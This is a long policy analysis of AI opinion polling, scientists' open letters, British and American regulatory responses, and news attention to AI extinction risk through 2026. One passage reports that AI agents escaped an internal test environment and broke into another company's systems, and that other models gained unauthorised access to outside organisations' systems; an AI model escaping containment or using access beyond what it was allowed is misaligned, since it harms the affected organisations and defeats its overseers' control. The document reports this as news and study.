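A sponsor can affect a poll's result through the people it interviews or the questions it asks. The Maryland researchers and the AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels of people who sign up to take surveys online. Fox News sampled from a voter file, and other surveys, such as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used panels recruited by random sampling. Random sampling is generally safer, because people who volunteer for surveys may be unusual in ways that weighting does not fix.

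The AI Policy Institute's sample does not seem especially hostile to AI. In its poll, 56 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited and 18 per cent were more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center (2026), which takes no position on AI policy, found 52 and 9 per cent in June, with 37 per cent equally concerned and excited. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found 63 and 14 per cent. The three polls offered different middle answers, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but concern led excitement by the smallest margin in the advocates' poll.

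The choice of question probably matters more. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America, and 39% said good and 39% said bad. Voters who use a chatbot every week may like it and still worry about AI in general. An industry group could cite that result as evidence that the public is divided, while an advocacy group could cite the question about an off switch as evidence that voters nearly all agree.

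The Gallup poll was sponsored by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. The sponsor had little reason to want a result in favour of slower development, but 80 per cent of respondents still chose the rules. After the 2026 election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. Respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

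### Why salience polls disagree

Cygnal also asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last at 1 per cent. In other polls from the same autumn, the share of people to whom AI mattered ranged from under 0.5 to 56 per cent, because pollsters meant very different things by "important".

The lowest figure comes from an October New York Times/Siena poll that asked people to name, in their own words, the issue most important to their vote. Under 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3 per cent picked AI as the country's most important problem. The highest comes from NBC's election-day exit poll, in which 56 per cent called data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*).

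| Poll, all 2026 | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Name the issue most important to their vote, with no list | Under 0.5% AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Pick the most important problem facing the country | 3% AI |
| NBC exit poll, November | Rate data centres as a factor in their vote | 56% major or crucial |

An open question favours whatever is already on people's minds, because they have to think of an answer themselves. The economy came first in the New York Times/Siena poll, at 22 per cent. A list helps people remember smaller issues. In July, Puck (2026) included AI in a list of 16 issues, and 2 per cent chose it as the biggest issue facing the country, while another 2 per cent put it second.

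Poll answers also depend on which options are listed. In August, 22 per cent of registered voters told Ipsos (2026) that the economy, unemployment and jobs were the country's most important problem. A week later the firm asked for the most important factor in their vote, and 47 per cent said the cost of living (Ipsos, *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters*, 2026), which was not an option in the first poll. The first poll had no AI option either, so the 3 per cent for AI in Reuters/Ipsos's October poll does not show that concern about AI had risen since the summer.

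Voters in the exit poll could call more than one issue a major factor, so a voter who chose data centres could also choose prices, immigration, health care and the president. If voters on average chose five issues out of eight, the average score would be over 60 per cent, and the 56 per cent for data centres would be slightly below it. The 56 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of other issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor, but that other issues mattered more. The networks have long shared an exit poll, so this is probably the same survey and not a second confirmation.

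All three figures could describe the same person. A voter in Ohio, for example, might blame a new data centre for a $40 rise in her monthly electricity bill. She might answer "prices" to an open question, pick the economy from a list of national problems, and call data centres a major factor when an exit pollster asks about them. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) interprets the polls this way, arguing that anger about data centres was part of a wider anger about prices. The low figures better measure how many people would choose a candidate because of AI alone. The exit poll suggests that many more would hold a candidate's position on data centres against them, along with other complaints.

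The poll question also asked about data centres. A voter can oppose a data centre because of its noise, water use or owner without having any opinion on whether advanced AI might escape human control. The 56 per cent therefore does not measure the share of voters for whom AI safety was a major factor.

### The argument over intense minorities

Before the election, industry-backed groups argued that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories that had other explanations. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of super PACs that supports AI safety candidates, replied that success in politics comes from "stitching together intense voters", even when there are few of them. Hashim and colleagues compared such voters to those who care most about guns or abortion. Neither issue has been a top-five concern for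 most voters, but each has enough single-issue voters to swing elections.

A hypothetical race with 400,000 voters shows when this could work. There, 0.5 per cent is 2,000 people. If half of them would have backed the safer candidate anyway and the other half switch to that candidate, the margin moves by 2,000 votes, or half a percentage point. With 3 per cent of voters, it moves by three points, enough to decide many close races. If the same 2,000 people all voted in a primary with 60,000 voters, their 1,000 switches would move the margin by more than three points.

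Voters can only switch if they know which candidate to switch to. Gun owners and abortion opponents have had decades of endorsements, scorecards and clear party positions to guide them. In July 2026, 52 per cent of adults told Ipsos they did not know which party had the better approach to AI. No more than 29 per cent were unsure about any of the other subjects in the poll, such as health care and crime. AI voters do have one advantage over gun-control voters, because few people seem to feel strongly on the other side. Only 5 per cent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents were "mostly excited" about AI, while 34 per cent were "mostly concerned".

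Campaigns acted as though the issue could win votes. Hashim and colleagues note that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime, and that one advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of extinction. But Reason notes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. This may be because Republicans had also turned against data centres, so voters had little choice between the parties on the issue.

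Carson called the Democrats' landslide "an AI earthquake" and told Curi (2026), in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, that voters had sent a clear message that they wanted rules for AI and data centres. The polls support this claim about the whole electorate much less well than his earlier point about small groups. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The industry groups were right that few people vote on AI, but they went too far if they concluded that politicians could safely ignore the subject.

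### What voters are worried about

Job loss is the most widespread worry about AI. In June 2026, 71 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in August 2024. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a *Newsweek* panel that young union members in Michigan feared for careers they had just started. He had no full answer for them and said policymakers did not have one yet either.

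Opposition to data centres has grown fastest. Emerson College Polling found that it rose from 42 per cent in December 2025 to 63 per cent by the summer of 2026. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Power prices are the main complaint, according to Reason, and Mills adds water and the environment. Opposition grew in 2026 because AI had begun to affect people's neighbourhoods and electricity bills, while general concern about AI hardly moved. Pew found that 52 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026. That share had jumped from 38 per cent between December 2022 and the following summer, as ChatGPT spread.

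Campaigners often see children's safety as the easiest place to start. Nick Penniman of Issue One told the same panel that he understood "the idea of starting with kids" but wanted broader federal oversight, including an agency able to evaluate AI systems before release. Many people express worry about catastrophe when pollsters raise it (61 per cent expect little or no control over superintelligence), but they rarely raise it themselves.

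These worries may have a common source. Mamo said voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one particular thing. The AI Policy Institute's questions about local data centres offer some support for this. When the only alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57 per cent wanted to ban new ones in their community, compared with 38 per cent when the alternative included AI safeguards. The safeguards did not cover power or water, so the drop suggests that some opposition to data centres is about AI. But they included retraining for workers as well as protection against extreme risks, and some people may simply have liked a compromise, so the survey cannot show which of these explains the drop.

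Voters support rules on catastrophic risk but put little pressure on legislators to pass them. Legislators can expect most constituents to approve of a vote for mandatory testing, but few to notice if the bill quietly dies in committee. Anger over data centres puts more pressure on politicians, but they can respond to it without regulating frontier models. A governor could make data centres pay for their own power, or a town could refuse to host one, and the companies could still train the same systems elsewhere.

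## Scientists' warnings and open letters since 2023

Scientists can influence officials without first winning over voters. Since 2023, AI researchers have tried to do this mainly by signing public statements. The statements helped put catastrophic risk on governments' agendas, most clearly in Britain, but neither the United States nor Britain has enacted any of their specific demands in national law.

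### What the signatories asked for

| Statement | Demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI laboratories stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None, beyond making the risk a global priority | over 350 at launch |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Governments agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026 | former heads of state, Nobel laureates and others |
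| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | over 50,000 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government supports international work on tools for slowing automated AI development | 1,386 AI company employees |

The pause letter made the most concrete demand, but no laboratory complied. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists almost 30 times as many. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) limits the request to models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, though critics often treated the letter as a call to stop AI research. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*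 (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed the letter. Musk announced a new AI company in July 2023.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety attracted more industry support because it asked for less. Its one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no measure that anyone could comply with or refuse. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories above 350.

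The two statements of 2025 returned to specific demands, this time addressed to governments. Campaigners launched the first during the UN General Assembly, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). One signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, used to run the body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty. The campaign's deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still described even a narrow ban on AI-made bioweapons as something for world leaders to negotiate.

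An unusual mix of people signed the October statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio with Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo 2026) reports that legislators in both countries introduced bills to ban superintelligence within a year of the statement. The statement may have encouraged them, but its signatories wanted a ban that could end, while *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett 2026) describes the ban in the American bill as permanent.

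### Warnings from inside the companies

In 2026 the most prominent warnings came from people building the technology. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked for the means to carry out a slowdown, rather than for a slowdown itself, because competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Altman and other leaders supported them, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026).

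An Anthropic researcher who resigned in early September warned that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace in a 3,800-word essay, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed his call within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month, a paper by Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to prepare for an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI (reported in Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

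Amodei made more detailed proposals than earlier signatories had. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he wanted outside evaluators to have offices, badges and laptops inside the companies, and that he immediately committed Anthropic to this. Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei also ranked possible agreements for governments by difficulty, with a ban on uses such as making biological weapons the easiest, shared testing before release harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI the hardest.

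Legislators quickly pressed the House Speaker to keep members in session, and company leaders signed their voluntary, non-binding accord with President Trump 17 days after Amodei's essay. The warnings probably contributed, but the midterm elections were also less than two months away and data centres were already unpopular.

### Washington after the 2023 letters

Some events of 2023 don't fit a simple sequence in which scientists warned and governments then acted. A Senate judiciary subcommittee held its hearing with Altman on 16 May, two weeks before the extinction statement. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

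In July the same subcommittee heard from Bengio, Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell about bioweapons and loss of control. Bengio and Russell had signed the pause letter, which is evidence that signatories gained access, although their scientific standing might have earned them an invitation anyway. That autumn the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed forums on AI, one of them partly about "doomsday scenarios". The resulting plan, published in May 2024, recommended $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left safety rules to the committees, but no such rules became law.

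President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further, requiring companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share their safety test results. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception, an idea that came from safety research. Experts therefore influenced the order's content, but it is much less clear whether the letters influenced the decision to issue it. The White House had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in 2022, and Biden's staff were working on AI before the extinction statement appeared. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had also added to Biden's concerns.

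Biden could act quickly because an executive order needs no vote in Congress. That also let Trump revoke the rule on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### Bletchley and the British institute

The evidence that the warnings influenced policy is stronger in Britain. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a policy paper that proposed no new AI law. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street's account mentioned existential threats. When the extinction statement came out six days later, Sunak said publicly that the government was looking at it "very carefully", and about a week after that he announced an international summit on AI safety. The statement had his attention, but the earlier meeting shows that he was already interested, and the company leaders he met there also signed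 the statement.

The British government's appointments are further evidence of the warnings' influence. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to lead a new £100 million AI taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had recently argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". At the Bletchley Park summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and Britain asked Bengio to lead an international scientific report. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which, unlike Biden's order, survived a change of government, though the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

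The institute cannot legally require companies to submit their models, so it relies on their cooperation. That dependence later became an argument against legislation. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

### Britain's missing AI bill

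Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the commitment in softer terms, but no bill followed. ControlAI built its British campaign around the broken promise. Its staff briefed parliamentarians one by one and asked each to sign a statement. The statement opens with the extinction warning from "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs" and ends with a call for the government to deliver the regulation. This is the best-documented use of the 2023 extinction statement, which campaigners turned into an argument for a particular law.

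lgonza, a member of a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and a co-author assessed the campaign, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. By 5 May 2026, 16 months after starting with no contacts, ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did the work. Nearly half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting, though those who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues.

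The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate bill, gained the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's average of about 70 a year at Westminster is impressive, but a new campaign can start with the people easiest to persuade, and Zero Hour's average includes slower later years. Friends of the Earth's campaign is a better guide to what signatures can achieve. It got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in support, and Parliament passed the law in 2008.

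Most of ControlAI's supporters have little power over the parliamentary timetable, which the government largely controls. Companies concentrate on ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts 314 AI-related meetings between technology department ministers and the industry or its supporters. Google and DeepMind had 37 of these, compared with 28 for all non-industry participants combined. ControlAI had no meetings with these ministers, though it did brief the prime minister's office.

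The campaign has influenced legislative drafts. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, used its advice to write an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, using a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to propose a law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government called it the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills introduced this way rarely pass without government help.

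Ministers have disagreed about what to do instead. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling in October to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. That month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, referred to the recent warnings from companies and their employees and promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Days later the government added its own clause to the cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

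ControlAI might claim some credit for the clause, since Sobel had tried to amend the same bill seven months earlier. However, Sobel's amendment and the clause give ministers different powers, and a July cyberattack involving OpenAI (Fortune, 2026) could have prompted the clause just as easily. No official has publicly credited the campaign.

The promised frontier AI law now looks unlikely. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that such a law might cut Britain off from the most advanced models. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

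### When officials act on a warning

The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who agree on what causes a problem and what to do about it. He argued that such networks have the most influence when officials are uncertain. In his work on agendas, John Kingdon argued that a proposal needs to be ready when a decision comes up, because officials seldom wait for one.

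Suppose an official must draft a reporting rule by Friday and define which models it covers. A letter warning that AI is dangerous won't help with that, but a note from three respected scientists that proposes a computing threshold and explains the number could go almost straight into the draft. If two of the three work for a company whose models fall just below the threshold, the official has reason to distrust the proposal. If other scientists call the threshold meaningless, the official may leave it out.

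Most of the open letters lacked at least one of these advantages. The pause letter made a clear demand, but mainly of companies, and no government was about to decide on a pause. The extinction statement had wide agreement but proposed nothing. It had the most influence in Britain, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was already looking for a way to act on AI.

Even a warning with most of the advantages can fail. Constantin reports that shortly before Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. She had a specific proposal and no AI product to sell, and the government was deciding its policy at the time. But Reynolds's objection concerned access to American models, and more evidence of danger would not have answered it. Scientists can help establish that a risk exists, but ministers still have to decide what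 to give up to reduce it.

### Experiments on public opinion

Expert warnings might also work indirectly, by changing what voters think. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested something close to this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more. This undercuts a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from bias and job losses. But the experiments did not isolate the effect of expertise, which would require showing people the same warning attributed to different sources, such as a university scientist, a chief executive or nobody.

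Climate researchers have studied the effects of expert agreement more directly. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The message greatly improved people's estimates of scientific agreement and slightly strengthened their own beliefs about climate change, but it did not directly increase support for public action. AI scientists agree less than climate scientists do, and most Americans already support AI rules, so a similar message about AI would probably change policy opinions little.

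### Disagreement, self-interest and repetition

Some prominent researchers reject the warnings. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has called the idea that AI will take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt, as it did to electricity. Others, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, accused the pause letter's signatories of feeding hype and ignoring people AI already harms.

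Surveys suggest that many AI researchers share these scientists' worries. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. Sandle reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The probabilities in the first survey are guesses, and researchers who build AI have no special skill at forecasting its effects on society. But legislators do not need certainty to require tests, and the disagreement among researchers is a better argument against a permanent ban than against measures that would show who is right.

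There is reason to suspect company signatories of self-interest. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit them. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it, and ABC News noted that both companies were preparing for potentially record-breaking share sales. Altman proposed licensing powerful models in 2023, then told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Self-interest explains the academics' warnings less well, and Hinton left Google in 2023 partly so that he could speak freely. A commitment that requires a company to give something up, such as giving outside evaluators a desk and a badge, is also more convincing than a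 signature.

The extinction statement was vague enough for people who disagreed about remedies to sign it together, which gave ControlAI a sentence to show cautious MPs. But its critics were right that it bound nobody, and its vagueness also let executives sign it and carry on as before. It helped get the subject onto the agenda but was of little use after that.

Repeated warnings may also lose their effect, especially if the predicted disaster does not arrive. Amodei complained in January 2026 that much of the alarm of 2023 and 2024 had used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and that opinion had then swung too far towards opportunity (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Yet the warnings of September 2026 got a faster political response than those of 2025, perhaps because they came from insiders and followed visible advances in the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*,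 Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. If he is right that they move slowly, scientists have to keep repeating their warnings, because they can't know when officials will be ready to decide.

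## News coverage of extinction risk and what followed it

News coverage can force officials to deal with a risk sooner than they would choose to. AI extinction risk has had several bursts of coverage since 2023, and after the largest, politicians responded within weeks or even days. They held hearings, issued an executive order and signed a voluntary accord, but Congress has not passed a law on the subject. Research on public attention helps explain the lack of a law by showing that attention usually fades faster than legislatures work.

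### The issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American interest in most domestic problems goes through five stages:

1. Before the public notices, the problem is already serious, and some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event alarms everyone else. People also become confident that the government can fix the problem quickly.
3. People gradually learn that a solution would be expensive, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit others, often millions of them.
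4. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored. By then another problem has usually reached the second stage.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that the government created at the peak usually remain.

Downs's example of a lasting institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s. Congress replaced it in 1975, though Head Start, a preschool programme that began there, still exists. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found more systematic support for Downs, showing that governments reorganised themselves most during or just after a peak of public concern.

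Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that most people do not suffer from, whose causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and that have no exciting qualities or have lost them. Extinction risk fits this description well. It has not yet harmed anyone, many people like using the products that might lead to it, and after the first shock television has nothing to film. Downs's theory therefore predicts short bursts of attention, unless newsworthy events keep happening.

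### Focusing events and policy windows

John Kingdon's theory is about when attention can lead to action. As Signé explains in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems that people want solved, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when the streams meet in a brief "policy window". Later researchers added a second window for the decision, because many issues reach the agenda and then stall. One of them, Øvald, argues that the first window produces only a commitment to act, such as Labour's 2024 promise to regulate frontier AI.

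A focusing event can suddenly open a policy window. Kingdon used the term loosely, for disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed it to sudden, rare events that are harmful or a sign of worse to come, that affect a particular place or group, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time.

Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) describes the aftermath of a focusing event as a fight over time. Advocates know their opportunity will be short, so they attach a proposal they already have to the event. Opponents try to delay until people start to think about the cost. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not report until 2004.

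People can still disagree about the remedy after a terrible event. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, commentators blamed guns, video games, music and parents. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few things it could easily legislate. The nuclear industry presented the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 as a success because its layers of backup systems had worked. An AI company could say the same about an incident it caught and disclosed itself.

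### How scandals activate opinion

In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Pepper Culpepper, who developed the theory of quiet politics, and Taeku Lee argue that one kind of focusing event, the corporate scandal, can turn vague discontent with big companies into anger that politicians have to answer. Political scientists call such discontent latent opinion because it has little effect until something activates it. A scandal also simplifies a technical subject into a story about who did wrong.

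Their evidence includes surveys of nearly 70,000 people in six countries. In one experiment, reported in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States twice in March 2023. In the second survey, a randomly chosen group read about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. The rest read a neutral article about a retailer.

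On a five-point scale, the scandal article raised Americans' support for regulating technology companies by 0.32 points and Britons' by 0.10. It had a larger effect on how important people said the issue was to them, raising it by 0.44 points overall and 0.55 in the United States. Strong support for regulation rose from 36 to 50 per cent among centrists and conservatives who read the article, and from 53 to 63 per cent among progressives who did.

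The effect on importance is the most relevant to AI safety, where majorities already favour rules but few people base their vote on them. However, participants read the article and answered the questions in the same survey, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have caused some of the anger.

The book's case studies show how scandals can affect laws. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026), Culpepper described a 2010 Senate hearing that exposed Goldman Sachs emails mocking an investment the bank was selling to its own clients. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, but they did not want to defend Goldman on television, and their opposition collapsed within days. According to Prospect, the 2008 financial crisis alone had not been enough to produce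 strong reform.

Other scandals had little effect. When investigators revealed in 2015 that Exxon's scientists had accurately predicted global warming decades earlier, Republicans' views on climate regulation hardly changed, because the parties had already taken opposing positions. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, left-leaning outlets blamed weak regulation, while right-leaning ones blamed its founder, a large Democratic donor. Their audiences drew different lessons, and no agreement on reform emerged.

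Lee told Grossmann that the average effect of all scandals might be small and that the book was about what is possible. The cases are therefore good evidence that a scandal can help pass a law, but not that one usually does.

### Waves of attention since 2023

The table lists official actions that followed each wave of coverage. Some would probably have happened anyway.

| Wave | What officials did next | Delay |
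|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | The Senate held a hearing with Sam Altman | 8 weeks |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Britain announced a safety summit; President Biden issued an executive order | About 1 week; 5 months |
| OpenAI board crisis, November 2023 | Britain's competition regulator asked for comments on OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft | 3 weeks |
| Resignations from OpenAI, May 2024 | A senator introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | 1 year |
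| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Two senators introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act | 2 weeks |
| Security incidents, July 2026 | Members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence | Up to 2 months |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Company leaders signed a voluntary accord with President Trump | 3 weeks |

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the share of AI articles with language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and language about warnings became up to three times as common, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). Most of the coverage of danger was not about extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an analysis of news about AI's negative effects in six regions, existential risks appeared in 9.0 per cent of European articles, and no region had a clearly higher share.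 Of 74 Swedish articles in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), nine were mainly about risk, compared with 16 about ethics.

The OpenAI board crisis received enormous coverage but did little for the safety debate. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Lichtenberg (2026) says in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that much of the public saw the crisis as a company's internal drama. The British regulator asked about market power, which suggests that officials saw it similarly.

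Attention to extinction then declined for well over a year, much as Downs would have predicted. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how people moved on and began using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and accused it of neglecting safety, his post on X was viewed 6.1 million times but drew nothing close to the political response that came later.

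Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares revived the argument in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its claim about superintelligence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) treats the book and the forecast *AI 2027* as the year's main statements of the case for near-certain catastrophe. The Senate bill followed the book so closely that its sponsors had almost certainly started writing it before the book was published.

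*'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI escaped an internal test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later called this a "warning shot". Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. These incidents meet most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, though the companies may have known about them before the public did.

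On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that they were "gambling with our lives". Two days later his post had over 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026). A similar resignation post by Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma in February got about 1 million views in its first 48 hours. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so the figures for all three men overstate the number of readers.

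### Why the response in 2026 was faster

Coxon's concerns were similar to those that led people to leave OpenAI and start Anthropic, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman point out in *'Gambling with our lives'*. But this time colleagues still at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of its safety teams, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon had left two months before his shares would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company for profit.

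Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed more than the argument had. Coxon's warning reached people who already distrusted AI companies. Opinion on data centres turned against the industry in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 77 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both moved to restrict data centres.

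This explanation fits the idea of latent opinion, and Schiff (2024) offers some further support. According to Signé, Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media influenced what Congress discussed when that attention concerned the economy, but not when it concerned ethics. Anger about electricity bills may have made politicians listen to a warning they would otherwise have ignored.

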